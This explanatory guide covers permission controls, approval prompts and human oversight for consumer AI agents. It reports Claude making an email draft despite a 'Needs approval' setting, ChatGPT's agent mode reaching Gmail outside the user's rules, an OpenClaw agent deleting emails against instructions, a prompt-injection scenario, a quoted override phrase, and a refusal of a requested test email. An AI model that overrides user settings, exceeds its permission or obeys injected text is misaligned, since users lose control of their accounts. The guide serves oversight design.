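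Two specialists set up each agent in a clean environment with a new account and looked through the menus for permission settings. They gave the chatbots access to a Gmail account made for the experiment and the desktop agents access to a folder. Then they asked each agent to do tasks it should have been able to do, such as drafting and sending an email, and repeated them under every available setting. Finally, they withdrew the permission and tried the tasks again. Because no ordinary users took part, the inspection shows what the controls did but not whether most people would understand them.

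ChatGPT's ordinary chat was the strictest. It required approval for every action that a permission covered, and Michael and Roesner found no way to turn this off or approve actions in advance. It also refused to send a test email that imitated a common prompt injection ("Ignore all previous instructions"), citing OpenAI's safety checks. The researchers count this refusal as a small loss of control because the user had asked for the email, but few people would want to send such a message, so the refusal seems to do little harm. Codex also asked for approval by default. Users could switch its automated reviewer on or off, but only for all the tools in a session at once.

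Claude offered three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, Claude still created an email draft without asking. In the browser's console, which displays a website's technical messages, the researchers saw that Claude had labelled the request as needing no approval. When they asked why, Claude claimed to have inferred permission from their prompt. They concluded that an automated reviewer was sometimes deciding in the user's place without notice. The user could switch it off only by withdrawing Claude's access to the email tool.

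Claude overruled the choice the researchers had made in the settings, and nothing on the ordinary screen told them so. Its inference was a reasonable guess about what they wanted, since they had asked for an email, and an unsent draft does little harm. But someone who relies on "Needs approval" for the email to Tom cannot tell from this result whether Claude would ever make the same inference about sending. Michael and Roesner reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. The label in the console is hard to dispute, but Claude's explanation of its own conduct is weak evidence because models are often wrong about why they did something.

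Claude Cowork works on files on the user's own computer. Once a user had let it read or delete files in a folder, Michael and Roesner found no way to withdraw that permission inside the app. New sessions started without it, but old sessions stayed in the history and kept their permissions when the user returned to them, contrary to a warning on the permission prompt. If the user gave Cowork a folder with a passport scan for the York booking and reopened the same session in August, Cowork could still read the scan. As far as the researchers could determine, the user could permanently remove the permission only through the computer's own settings, where those existed, or by uninstalling the app.

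ChatGPT's agent mode had the largest gap. The researchers could not set any permissions for its remote browser, so they could not approve or refuse its actions there. Agent mode freely took actions that needed permission in the ordinary chat, such as opening Gmail. The same company therefore offered both the strictest and the loosest control in the study over the same mailbox, depending on whether the user was in the ordinary chat or agent mode. Such an agent may still stop to ask the user a question, but whether it does depends on the model's judgement, not on a rule the user has set.

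Michael and Roesner conclude that commercial agents tend towards two extremes, either asking so often that users will tire of it or handing the decision to software that users can barely see or adjust. They could not inspect the companies' code, and they note that these products change quickly and do not always behave the same way twice. Codex fits this pattern less well than Claude does because it has a visible switch.

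### What has changed in ChatGPT

OpenAI has since given ChatGPT's users more choice. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four levels of permission for connected apps, although not every account or app offers all of them:

- "Always ask" produces a prompt before ChatGPT reads anything from the app or changes anything in it.
- "Allow read actions" lets it read freely but requires a prompt before any change.
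- "Allow low-risk actions" approves minor actions automatically, while riskier ones may need confirmation or meet with a refusal.
- "Allow all actions" removes the additional prompts for everything the app supports, and OpenAI warns that it carries elevated risk.

Users can choose a default for the whole account and then make exceptions. Someone with two Gmail addresses could let ChatGPT read the one that receives travel confirmations and make it ask before opening the other. OpenAI leaves "Allow all actions" out of the standard account-wide menu, so a user normally has to choose it for an individual app or connection, which makes it harder to remove every safeguard at once by accident.

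Users can also change these rules from the approval card, which describes the app and the proposed action and lets them decline it or allow it once. Depending on the account and the action, the card may also offer to allow future low-risk actions or to "always allow" supported ones. A person hurrying to finish one job can therefore set a standing rule for all later jobs. OpenAI doesn't offer "always allow" for actions that need additional safety review, and it may refuse a sensitive action without showing a card.

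Under the "low-risk" setting, OpenAI's system judges which actions are risky. The company's examples of actions that may need more review include sending a message, making a purchase, sharing sensitive personal information, and creating or editing a record. A calendar entry is arguably a record, so a user who picks this setting can't be sure whether ChatGPT will ask before adding the York stay. In this respect the setting resembles the hidden reviewer that Michael and Roesner found in Claude, though the user has chosen it by name and can go back to "Always ask".

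An app stays connected when the user changes its permissions. If a user switches Gmail to "Always ask", ChatGPT keeps the access that Google has granted but has to ask before using it. To end that access, the user has to disconnect the account in ChatGPT's settings, and the provider may have a separate control for unlinking it. Users can easily overlook this because choosing a stricter setting can feel like withdrawing access.

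These changes move ChatGPT's connected apps away from the constant prompting that Michael and Roesner found in June, and let users choose how far to reduce it. OpenAI's help page covers connected apps but not the remote browser in agent mode, so it is not evidence that the company has closed that gap.

### The products compared

The table lists the main controls in each product. The entries for Muse are based mostly on Meta's announcements, while those for Claude, Cowork and agent mode come from tests that are now several months old.

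| Question | Muse | ChatGPT with connected apps | ChatGPT's agent mode | Claude | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the evidence come from? | Meta and Axios, September 2026 | OpenAI, current help page | Michael and Roesner, May–June 2026 | Michael and Roesner, May–July 2026 | Michael and Roesner, May–June 2026 |
| Which actions need approval? | Sensitive ones, such as emails and purchases | Depends on the setting, from every action to very few | None that the user can specify | Those marked "Needs approval", with exceptions | Reading or deleting files in a folder, until the user first agrees |
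| What decides whether an action goes ahead? | Sentinel, which may refer it to the user | The user's settings and answers, plus OpenAI's safety checks | No permission rule that the user can set | The user, or sometimes an automated reviewer | The user at first, then the agent within that permission |
| Can the user switch prompts off? | In part, by authorising tasks in advance | Yes, for some apps and accounts | There are no permission prompts | Yes, with "Always allow" | In effect, by granting access once |
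| Can the user revoke access? | Yes, for each service | Yes, by disconnecting the account | There is no permission to revoke | Yes, for each tool | Not inside the app, for an old session |

Muse is the only product in the table whose maker describes a separate agent, Sentinel, that stands between the main agent and the internet. This is an advantage in principle, but the sources that describe Sentinel include no outside test like Michael and Roesner's walkthrough. Reuters' tests involved Signal, which Muse reached by another path. ChatGPT's rules are easier to understand, because the user can pick a level by name and knows roughly when a card should appear.

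OpenAI asks users to review the app, the account and the action before they approve, but its help page does not say whether the approval card for a hotel booking would show the details found on a booking page. Accuracy matters as much as detail. The warning in Cowork's prompt, for example, gave users the wrong idea of how long their permission would last.

With Muse, the user can also open the hotel's checkout page in its browser and check the dates there instead of relying on the prompt. Sheasha describes the virtual machine as a computer that the user and Muse share. The user can type a password directly into its browser, which is a limited form of takeover. ChatGPT's connected apps have no equivalent screen. A user who dislikes a proposed calendar entry can decline the card and make the entry in the calendar app.

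Muse keeps what Meta calls a complete audit trail of everything the agent has done and plans to do. The list of plans could be as useful as the history, because a user who reads it in time can stop a step before it happens. When Michael and Roesner tested Claude, the decisive record was in the browser's console, where almost no ordinary user would look. A plain-language log would have let anybody see that Claude had made the draft without asking. Few people will read a log every day, but it is the obvious place to look when an unexpected message turns up.

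An unanswered prompt should count as a refusal, and the descriptions of Muse and ChatGPT suggest that it does. An email that Sentinel has referred to the user cannot go out without approval, and ChatGPT shows its card before the action runs. Neither Meta's launch statement nor OpenAI's help page gives a time limit. Waiting is harmless for the email to Tom, but the hotel room could sell out or rise in price before the user replies.

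### The hotel job in Muse and in ChatGPT

Suppose the user has connected a mailbox and a calendar to Muse, set up Link for payments, and gives Muse the York job in the evening. Muse opens hotel sites in its cloud browser and keeps working after the user puts the phone away. Sentinel checks each outgoing request, but the user isn't notified about the searches. When Muse is ready to pay, it should request the user's approval, and the user can open the browser to compare the page with the approval request. If the user agrees, Link supplies a single-use card number.

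Muse may then add the stay to the calendar without another prompt. Meta gives emails and purchases as examples of sensitive actions, and an entry in the user's own calendar seems to be a lower-risk task that an earlier permission can cover. The email to Tom needs a second approval. If the user has gone to bed by then, the email waits until morning, but the room is booked and the calendar is up to date. The user answers two prompts in total, one for the booking and one for the email, both of which are hard to reverse.

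In ChatGPT, the number of approval cards depends on the setting. Suppose the user has connected the same accounts and a booking app that accepts reservations. Under "Allow read actions", ChatGPT can look at the calendar, the confirmation email and Tom's address without asking. It should show three cards, for the reservation, the calendar entry and the message. Under "Always ask", the three read actions also need cards, for a total of six, and searching for rooms through the booking app could add a seventh. Most users would probably tolerate three cards for one weekend away but find six a nuisance.

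"Allow read actions" is therefore close to Muse's default, with one extra question about the calendar. ChatGPT's version is more predictable, because the user knows that every change in a connected app should produce a card. Muse's version requires less of the user but depends more on Meta's view of which actions are sensitive.

Suppose one hotel's listing contains a hidden instruction to forward the guest's recent emails to a stranger. In Muse, the classifiers might detect the instruction. If they miss it and Muse follows it, Sentinel should still refer the outgoing email to the user. In ChatGPT, forwarding an email should produce a card under "Allow read actions". Both products would then rely on the user to notice the unfamiliar address. If a ChatGPT user had chosen "Allow all actions" for the mailbox, no card would appear, and only OpenAI's other safety checks would remain.

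These protections apply to the routes that the makers anticipated. In June, ChatGPT's agent mode could have done the same job by opening Gmail in its remote browser, where the user's rule for the Gmail connection had no effect. Muse read Signal messages through notifications even though nobody had connected Signal. Before delegating the York trip to Muse, a careful user would therefore check the permissions granted on the phone, starting with notifications, as well as the list of connected apps. If the agent has its own browser, the user would also stay signed out of any account that the job does not need.

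## Choosing what to delegate and setting limits in advance

Before the York job starts, the user can decide which steps the agent may take alone, which it must ask about first, and which it should not be able to take. The consequences of a mistake matter more here than the difficulty of the step.

### Sorting actions by what could go wrong

Some errors can do much more harm than others, even within one job. A grocery agent that buys the wrong brand of yoghurt wastes a few dollars, but if it buys a sauce containing peanuts for someone allergic to them, it could put that person in hospital.

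Whether a mistake can be undone depends on both the action and when the user notices the mistake. A user can cancel a refundable hotel booking for free until the deadline, but after that it is as final as a non-refundable one.

Some actions also affect other people. Tom may buy a train ticket because of the message, and correcting the message the next day won't get his money back. A calendar entry normally affects only the user, unless the agent adds Tom as a guest and the calendar service emails him an invitation.

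Access to sensitive data matters even when an agent changes nothing. An agent that searches a mailbox for a hotel confirmation may also see medical letters. People differ about what they will share, so one rule can't suit everybody. Michael and Roesner give the example of a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. That rule would frustrate a customer of a specialist travel service, but would still be too loose for somebody who never wants to share a passport. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 205 people about such choices using short invented scenarios, and designed a preliminary model to predict their answers.

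Finally, some choices depend on taste. The agent can check whether a hotel has a room on the right dates, but it can't look up whether the user would prefer an old inn to a modern chain. Offering a shortlist is usually better than guessing.

The table applies all five considerations to some common errands.

| Action | Cost of an error | Can the user undo it? | Effect on others | Sensitive data | Taste | Sensible arrangement |
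|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grocery order | A few dollars an item, much more with an allergy | Usually, until the shop packs the order | Small | Home address, diet | Moderate, and past orders help | The agent fills the basket and the user checks it once |
| Refundable hotel | Small before the deadline, the full price after it | Yes, until the deadline | Small | Name, card, travel dates | High | The user picks from a shortlist and confirms the booking |
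| Non-refundable hotel | The full price | No | Small | The same | High | The user checks every detail before payment |
| Calendar entry | A minute's work, or a missed appointment | Yes | None, unless it invites guests | Low | Low | The agent acts alone |
| Message to a friend | Embarrassment or a wasted journey | No | Direct | Whatever the agent includes | High, since the words are personal | The agent drafts and the user sends |

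Companies sort permissions in a similar way. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan divides an invented firm's 15 agent permissions into three tiers: those an agent normally gets, those it gets with a justification, and those it normally doesn't get. Reading email and sending it outside the company are separate permissions. Noyan includes no permission for writing to the firm's databases because the firm never lets agents do that.

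### A rule for when to ask

The table does not show exactly when a question is worth the interruption. Eric Horvitz worked on this problem in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), using a calendar assistant called LookOut. When a Microsoft Outlook user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or filled in a draft appointment without asking. Horvitz had trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar.

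Horvitz compares the options by expected utility, the average value of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. Let G mean that the user has the goal in question, A that the software acts, and p the probability of G given the evidence. The symbol ¬ means "not", and each outcome has a utility u between 0 and 1. Then:

- Acting is worth p·u(A,G) + (1 − p)·u(A,¬G).
- Not acting is worth p·u(¬A,G) + (1 − p)·u(¬A,¬G).

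Acting and not acting have equal expected utility when the probability that the user wants the action is at a threshold, p*. If a is the gain from acting when the user wants the action, u(A,G) − u(¬A,G), and b is the harm from acting when the user doesn't, u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G), then p* = b/(a + b). If an unwanted action does nine times as much harm as a wanted one does good, the software should act only when it is more than 90% sure the user wants the action.

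Asking the user is a third option. It is usually better than taking an unwanted action, but worse than taking a wanted one, because the user has to answer. Horvitz therefore derives two thresholds. The software does nothing below the lower one, asks between them, and acts above the upper one.

A personal agent usually starts from an explicit request, so it mostly has to choose between acting and asking first. For this choice, let p be the chance that the action it has prepared is right, L the loss if it is wrong, q the chance that the user catches the error when asked, and c the cost of asking. If the agent acts at once, the expected loss is (1 − p)L. If it asks, the user pays c and still suffers the errors that slip through, for a total of c + (1 − q)(1 − p)L. Asking is cheaper when

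q(1 − p)L > c.

The left side is the expected loss that a question prevents. Horvitz's method has no term for a user who approves a mistake, so q is an addition to it.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the agent is right 98% of the time, the user catches 60% of its errors, and answering a question takes ten cents' worth of attention. Asking then saves an average of 0.6 × 0.02 = 1.2 cents per dollar at risk, so it breaks even when an error would lose the user $8.33.

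| Action | Loss if wrong (L) | Expected saving from asking | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar slip | $1 | $0.012 | No |
| One wrong grocery item | $6 | $0.072 | No |
| Refundable room | $44.50 on average | $0.534 | Yes |
| Non-refundable room | $400 | $4.80 | Yes |

The figure for the refundable room assumes that nine times out of ten the user notices a mistake before the cancellation deadline, at a cost of $5 in time, and otherwise loses $400. Free cancellation reduces the expected loss, but in this example it is still worth having the agent ask a question.

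When an agent buys groceries, it is worth asking the user to check the whole basket once, but not to check each item separately. With 30 items, each 98% likely to be right, the agent will get 0.6 of an item wrong on average. At $6 an item, the expected loss is $3.60, of which the user would catch $2.16. Reading the list takes longer than answering a simple question, but even if it costs 50 cents of the user's time, it saves more than that. Thirty separate questions would cost $3 to save the same $2.16.

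For expensive purchases, user fatigue reduces the value of asking more than better agent accuracy does. Asking about the $400 room would still be worthwhile if the agent were right 99.9% of the time, since the expected saving would be 24 cents. At 98% accuracy, asking would not be worthwhile if the user had stopped reading and caught only one error in a hundred, because the saving would fall to 8 cents.

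### What the rule leaves out

The agent can't easily know p, the chance that its action is right. If it has misread "the weekend of 15 May", it may be as confident about the wrong dates as about the right ones. An average of 98% also doesn't apply to a hotel page with a hidden instruction, where an attacker has chosen the action and p may be close to zero. The user should therefore set a rule in advance that the agent asks before making payments or sending messages, however confident it is.

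The loss L is the user's loss, expressed as a single sum of money. Tom's wasted train fare belongs in it, but a user in a hurry may not count it. A leaked medical letter has no obvious price. Averages also don't show how much a loss hurts, since a $400 loss that only annoys one person can take another's food money for the month.

The downside of asking also varies. A question is more disruptive when the user is busy, and a room may sell out while the agent waits for an answer. Horvitz timed LookOut's users and found that they wanted longer to read a long message before accepting help with the calendar, so he made LookOut wait longer after long messages before offering it. LookOut also let users set the two thresholds themselves. Few people would do that today with a formula, but many could with a choice such as "ask above $20". Each question can also make the user less attentive to the next,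 so a rule applied to each question separately will lead the agent to ask too many.

The agent may also have a better option than acting or asking. Horvitz recommends "doing less" but doing it correctly when the software is unsure. For example, when LookOut couldn't find a date in a message, it showed the relevant week instead of guessing. In the York job, leaving the email as a draft and booking a room with free cancellation both reduce L.

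### Account access and standing rules

The broadest limit is which accounts the agent can reach. Security engineers have long followed the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its job requires. Current sign-in systems make this difficult. Most services use a standard called OAuth, whose consent screen lets a user give one program access to their account on another without sharing the password. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues object in *PAuth* that OAuth grants a whole kind of operation, such as transferring money, when the task may need only a transfer of $100 to Bob. They propose tying the authorisation to the task the user submitted.

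Until services offer that, users can narrow the access themselves. They can create a separate calendar for travel and connect only that one, or have booking confirmations sent to an email address used only for that purpose. This takes a few minutes, and the limit holds even if the agent misunderstands what it reads.

Standing rules work within that access. A useful rule names a kind of action and when it applies, such as "allow emails to Tom about York, ask before any other email, never send attachments". Many settings menus can't express this because they have only one switch for the whole email tool. The system in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) can, because it checks the full contents of each call, and does so outside the agent. The owner of the data sets one set of rules, and another set can narrow what a particular agent may do. No rule can give the agent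 more access than the account's own credential allows.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) points out that existing systems mainly define permissions in technical units meant for developers, such as tools and their inputs. For example, a user who wants the agent to tell Tom about York would have to write a rule about an email tool and its list of recipients.

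### Instructions in ordinary language

Users can also state limits in the request, such as "Spend no more than $400, and don't email anyone except Tom." This is the easiest and most expressive method, since users can add preferences that no settings menu offers, such as "somewhere quiet, but not gloomy". But the limit is only text for the model to read. The model will usually comply, though it may misread the limit, lose track of it in a long job, or follow a contrary instruction on a web page. In early 2026, an OpenClaw agent deleted emails from an inbox even though its user had told it to wait for her approval.

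An enforced limit works whether or not the model follows its instructions. If separate software refuses payments above $400, a larger payment will fail even if the agent has completely misunderstood the budget. Removing access is a stronger safeguard. Noyan argues that an agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have, however it reasons. But software can enforce only what someone has stated precisely. It can easily enforce "no more than $400" but can't enforce "not gloomy", so it makes sense to set enforced limits on money, recipients and accounts and leave matters of taste in the request.

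Some systems try to turn ordinary language into an enforced limit. In *AC4A* (2026), a user can ask that the agent see only July in their calendar, and a language model converts the request into a formal permission. The user reviews the permission, and can change it, before it takes effect. In the York example, the permission would cover 14 to 16 May. The review matters because the model could choose the wrong month or let the agent edit the calendar as well as read it, and the software would then enforce that mistake.

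### How 21 proposed systems handle limits

Michael and Roesner sort 21 proposed permission systems by how they handle a user's rule at three stages. *Specification* is how the user states the rule, such as in a sentence, through a fixed menu, or by writing a program. *Derivation* is how the system turns that statement into an internal rule. Some systems translate it exactly, some have an AI model interpret it, and some skip the statement and predict what the user would want. *Enforcement* is how the system detects violations while the agent is running.

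Enforcement decides whether a limit is more than a request. The table applies the main types to one rule, "pay no more than $400".

| Type of enforcement | What happens to the rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent reads the rule and tries to follow it | The agent can misread or ignore it |
| External | Another party, such as the provider of a tool, checks the amount | The user depends on that party's rules |
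| AI guardrail | A second model judges whether the payment breaks the rule | It can make mistakes, and attackers can mislead it |
| Code written by AI | A model writes a check, which then runs | The check itself may be wrong |
| Automation without AI | A fixed program compares the amount with 400 | It covers only what the user can state exactly |
| User in the loop | The user looks at each payment | The user has to keep paying attention |

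Michael and Roesner look for three qualities in the proposals: little work for the user, rules with a precise formal basis, and enforcement that gives the same result every time. Twelve systems aim for the first, eleven for the second and twelve for the third, but none fully achieves all three. Five combine little work with predictable enforcement, but none of these also has formal rules. Precise rules tend to take effort to write, and systems that spare users this effort often rely on an AI model to guess or interpret. Michael and Roesner still think it is technically feasible to combine all three qualities, because the proposals already achieve them in pairs.

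Most of the 21 proposals were preprints when Michael and Roesner reviewed them, and the classification describes how they are built without measuring how well people manage with them. It counts systems that ask the user about each action as predictable enforcement, so the results overstate how well the proposals serve users who want fewer prompts. Nearly all the proposals assume that the company providing the agent can be trusted, and only one considers a user who wants to keep private data from that company.

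### Expiry and revocation

A permission needed for one weekend should expire automatically when the weekend ends, so that ending it doesn't depend on anyone remembering. Otherwise, an agent that needed the mailbox to find a hotel confirmation can still read it months later, when the user has forgotten about it.

Researchers have paid surprisingly little attention to letting users change or withdraw a permission later. Michael and Roesner found that only six of the 21 proposals clearly allow this, and two of those allow changes only between sessions. Commercial agents do better, despite the trouble with old sessions in Claude Cowork.

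Withdrawing one permission may not end an agent's access, because *AC4A* acknowledges that permissions can overlap. If the user has allowed an agent to read "the calendar for May" and also "the calendar for 14–16 May", the agent can still read those three days after the user deletes the second permission. Removing information the agent has already collected is a separate step. TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* (2026) notes that Muse's users can tell the agent to forget specific information.

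An agent may also take time to prepare an approved action and carry it out after the user has changed their mind. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) collected 17 security advisories about since-fixed faults in three agent products. In 12, the approval didn't cover what the agent did, and in the other five, the approval still stood after the facts it was based on had changed. Santos-Grueiro proposes checking the authorisation at the moment the change takes effect. Seventeen advisories can't show how common such faults are, but these came from products in use.

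### Rules that fit one case and fail the next

Software can do the wrong thing even when it enforces a user's rule perfectly. The rule "always share travel plans with Tom" suits the York weekend, but it would also tell Tom about the next trip, a surprise for his birthday. Michael and Roesner criticise two proposals that turn a user's answers into lasting rules with no way to prevent or reverse this, because a single decision may not hold in all future circumstances.

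*Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test platform for comparing ways of involving users in such decisions. It gives the example of an agent that manages an inbox and is asked for the details of a family reunion. The sender may be a relative or a stranger, and perhaps only the user knows which. A rule to share family plans with relatives doesn't help if the agent can't tell whether the sender is a relative.

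On this platform, Brigham and colleagues tested six permission assistants, which divide decisions between the user and the software in different ways, in three scenarios. User input could considerably strengthen privacy and security, and AI assistance could reduce the mental effort of deciding. No design did best in every context. Three synthetic responders, programs that simulate people, stood in for users, so the results show how the designs perform if people behave in certain ways, not how people actually behave. Still, permission fatigue was one of the behaviours that mattered, which suggests that a design tested only with an attentive user will look better than it is.

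A narrow rule with an end date goes wrong less often than a broad permanent one. For example, permission to tell Tom about York doesn't let the agent reveal a surprise birthday trip. A broad permission also applies to cases the user hasn't imagined yet. Broad rules are safer when they forbid an action or require the agent to ask first, because a mistaken refusal usually only delays the user.

### Limits on payments

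Money is the easiest thing to limit precisely, because software can check the amount and recipient of every payment. Asking the user first gives them a chance to catch an error, while a cap reduces L in the rule above even if nobody is watching.

Stripe says that Muse pays with the customer's saved payment method at more than a million businesses that accept Link. Elsewhere, Link issues a single-use virtual card for the approved purchase only. Such a card would also stop the agent from spending money approved for a hotel on train tickets.

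A spending cap can apply to each payment, to one merchant or to a period. An agent with a cap of $400 per payment could still make five payments of $390, so a monthly cap would help by limiting the total. The user should also set the cap close to the expected price. If a hotel room should cost about $180, a cap of $200 will stop a second night or an expensive extra that a cap of $1,000 would allow.

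Signed payment mandates, such as those in the Agent Payments Protocol that Google announced in September 2025, also record what the user agreed to buy. A user who is present signs a digital statement of the exact items and price. A user who will be absent signs conditions instead, such as a refundable room in York for under $200 a night. Any later change to the statement invalidates the signature, so the seller and the payment company can check that the agent hasn't altered the order. The signature proves that the user approved the statement, but not that they read it, so they may still sign for the wrong dates if the agent entered them incorrectly.

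Britain's first AI purchase by direct bank payment, the nine pizzas of November 2026, used a simpler kind of mandate. The payment company TrueLayer ran the trial with the pizza chain Papa Johns and banks including Lloyds and NatWest, in a test programme of the Financial Conduct Authority, the country's financial regulator. It worked in four steps:

1. The customer links a bank account to their Papa Johns account and approves this in the bank's own app, so the agent never receives a password.
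2. The customer sets a spending limit with the bank, for each merchant or for a period of time.
3. The agent helps with the order and requests the payment.
4. The bank compares the payment with the limit and declines anything above it.

The Papa John's trial used variable recurring payments, which let a company take repeated payments of different amounts under one approval (Dina, 2026, *Papa John's AI agent pays from a bank account*). The customer can cancel this mandate at any time through the merchant or the banking app. The bank enforces the limits instead of the agent, and it doesn't need to understand the conversation about pizza to do so. A single small order shows that the banks' systems can carry such a payment, but it hardly tests how well the limits work when an agent is confused or manipulated.

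The agent in the trial also worked for the seller. Neely (2026), in *The first agent payment was a pizza*, points out that Papa Johns' agent shaped the conversation and the choices the customer saw, and compares it to a sales channel. Agents that work for buyers are still rare in some large markets. According to Neely, Uber told investors that other companies' agents placed only four ride bookings and about 500 food orders in Halloween week, out of roughly 320 million rides and orders. A bank's limit stops both kinds of agent from spending too much, but it can't stop a seller's agent from steering the customer towards a more expensive pizza within the limit.

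## Checking the agent's work while it is under way

A spending cap can stop an agent from paying too much for a hotel room, but not from booking one for the wrong weekend. A person has to look at the work to catch that mistake. The user can read the agent's plan before it starts, watch it live, have it pause at checkpoints, or wait until it reports that it has finished. Suppose the user in the York job wants to arrive on Friday, but the agent has interpreted the request as Saturday.

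| When the user looks | What the user has to do | When the wrong date can come to light | What it takes to fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the start | Read a short plan | Before the agent searches, if the plan gives the dates | Changing one line |
| Throughout | Keep watching the browser | When the agent picks the dates, if the user is looking just then | Interrupting, or taking over for a few clicks |
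| At a checkpoint before payment | Come back when the agent pauses | When the booking form is ready | A new search and a new form |
| At the end | Read the confirmation | After the agent has paid and written to Tom | Cancelling the room, if the hotel allows it, and writing to Tom again |

Users can combine these arrangements, but all of them depend on the user noticing the wrong date when it is on the screen, and people often don't notice.

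### Reading the plan first

Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system for supervising agents that use a browser, lets the user edit the agent's plan before the agent acts. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone buying museum tickets who changes the plan so that the agent uses the museums' own websites instead of resellers. The change takes a few seconds and saves the user from a reseller's fee at checkout.

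People seem to read plans more critically than individual permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of permission prompts. Users also reject sound plans when they think of something better, so a rejection doesn't prove that they found a mistake. Most permission prompts also concern harmless commands, so there is less to reject. Still, users are unlikely to reject so many plans without reading them.

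A plan is most useful for catching misunderstandings, such as the wrong arrival day. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Should Users Check?* that errors early in a task often come from a poorly communicated goal. A plan is much less useful for catching slips in execution. In one of their hotel bookings, the agent's list of actions included a click on 4 July while the page had 9 July selected, so a plan with the right date would not have revealed the error. A plan also can't include what the agent hasn't seen yet, such as the hotel's cancellation terms. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite an earlier study by He and colleagues, in which involving users in the planning did not lead them to trust the agent to the right degree.

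### Watching live and taking over

A user who watches the browser can catch a mistake like the July date as it happens. In Magentic-UI, one panel lists the agent's steps in text and another shows the browser, which the user can take over at any point. Taking over is useful for anything that is quicker to do than to explain, such as picking two dates on a booking site's calendar.

Some agents also hand over control themselves, but usually because they are stuck. When Zhou and colleagues tried nine agent systems, most ran a task from start to finish, and the others paused because they lacked something such as login or payment details. Users can't tell from such a pause whether the work so far is right. Six of the eight people in their first study said that even though they could take control, they were unsure when to check. One of them would rather do a task personally than check every step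 of an agent's work.

In practice, people look away. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its work without much thought. One scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked in the background. Another would give an agent its instructions, do something else and come back only to inspect what it had built. (Pattie Maes, who defended delegation in the 1997 debate, is one of the authors.)

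Even people who keep watching an agent may see less of a page than they would if they were working alone. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built 16 small websites in the style of well-known shops, social networks and video services. Each contained one manipulative design, or "dark pattern", such as a ticked box that shares the customer's data or an extra item slipped into the cart. Twenty-two people each did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's browser agent Operator on the other eight. When supervising, they watched recordings of Operator. They could pause the video, let it run to signal approval, or skip the task to object, but they couldn't take over.

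| Manipulative design | Avoided by people working alone | Avoided by people supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Box already ticked to share data | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded consent question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Extra item in the cart | 70.0% | 100.0% |
| Forced disclosure of personal information | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Important information in disguise | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |
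| Misleading signs of what other customers did | 100.0% | 90.9% |

Across the 16 designs, people did better as supervisors on ten, equally well on four and worse on two. The paper's text reports 14 improvements, which doesn't match its results. Each percentage is based on only about ten to twelve people, so the drop from 40% to 25% on the registration page could reflect a difference of one person. The jump on the ticked box is harder to attribute to chance.

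It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the supervision. In an earlier part of the study, Operator avoided 11 of the designs without any supervisor and stopped to ask on the other five: the ticked box, the consent question, the forced disclosure, the disguised information and the registration page. Supervisors did worst on the same five. So Operator may account for much of the near-perfect results on the other 11, and people often chose badly when the decision was left to them. Tang and colleagues attribute more of the success to the supervisors' caution, because many ended a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. This is safe, but it also ends some tasks that would have gone well, which the avoidance rates don't measure.

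The supervisors saw the agent's plan as text on one side of the screen and its actions on the other, as in many browser agents. Eight said they switched back and forth and often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Several looked only at the product it had selected, and one said, "I did not even see other ones." Another accepted the agent's choice of bin bags, then went back to the site and decided that they were probably too small. Participants reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66% of the tasks they supervised, compared with 59% of those they did alone. Reported noticing was therefore slightly lower under supervision, even though avoidance improved.

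Someone watching an agent book a room in York could have the same trouble. The agent opens one hotel's page, the user follows it there, and neither looks at the cheaper hotel listed next to it. Tang and colleagues suggest highlighting on the page itself what the agent has read and which options it has considered, so that users don't have to divide their attention between two panels.

### Checking only at the end

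Many people would prefer not to watch an agent while it works. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, 8 of the 12 participants wanted to leave the agent running while they did something else. The participants, all employees of a large technology company, used Magentic-UI to run three tasks at once. They were better equipped than most users to check the agent's work, because they could change the plan, take over the browser and read the agent's record of what it had done.

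Participants still accepted a lot of wrong work. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or had technical problems, the person and agent together got one of nine pizza orders wrong, five of ten recipe searches, and ten of twelve calculations of what a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In the failed pizza order, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two.

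The logs were long and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried to improve them. They tested three kinds of summary, then built a display that showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. Twelve new participants found errors faster with this display, but their accuracy did not improve meaningfully, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. A test this small could have missed a modest gain in accuracy, but the rise in misplaced confidence is a bad sign. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had approached the task reasonably. A summary of the process can encourage this mistake, because a sensible series of steps may still contain one wrong click.

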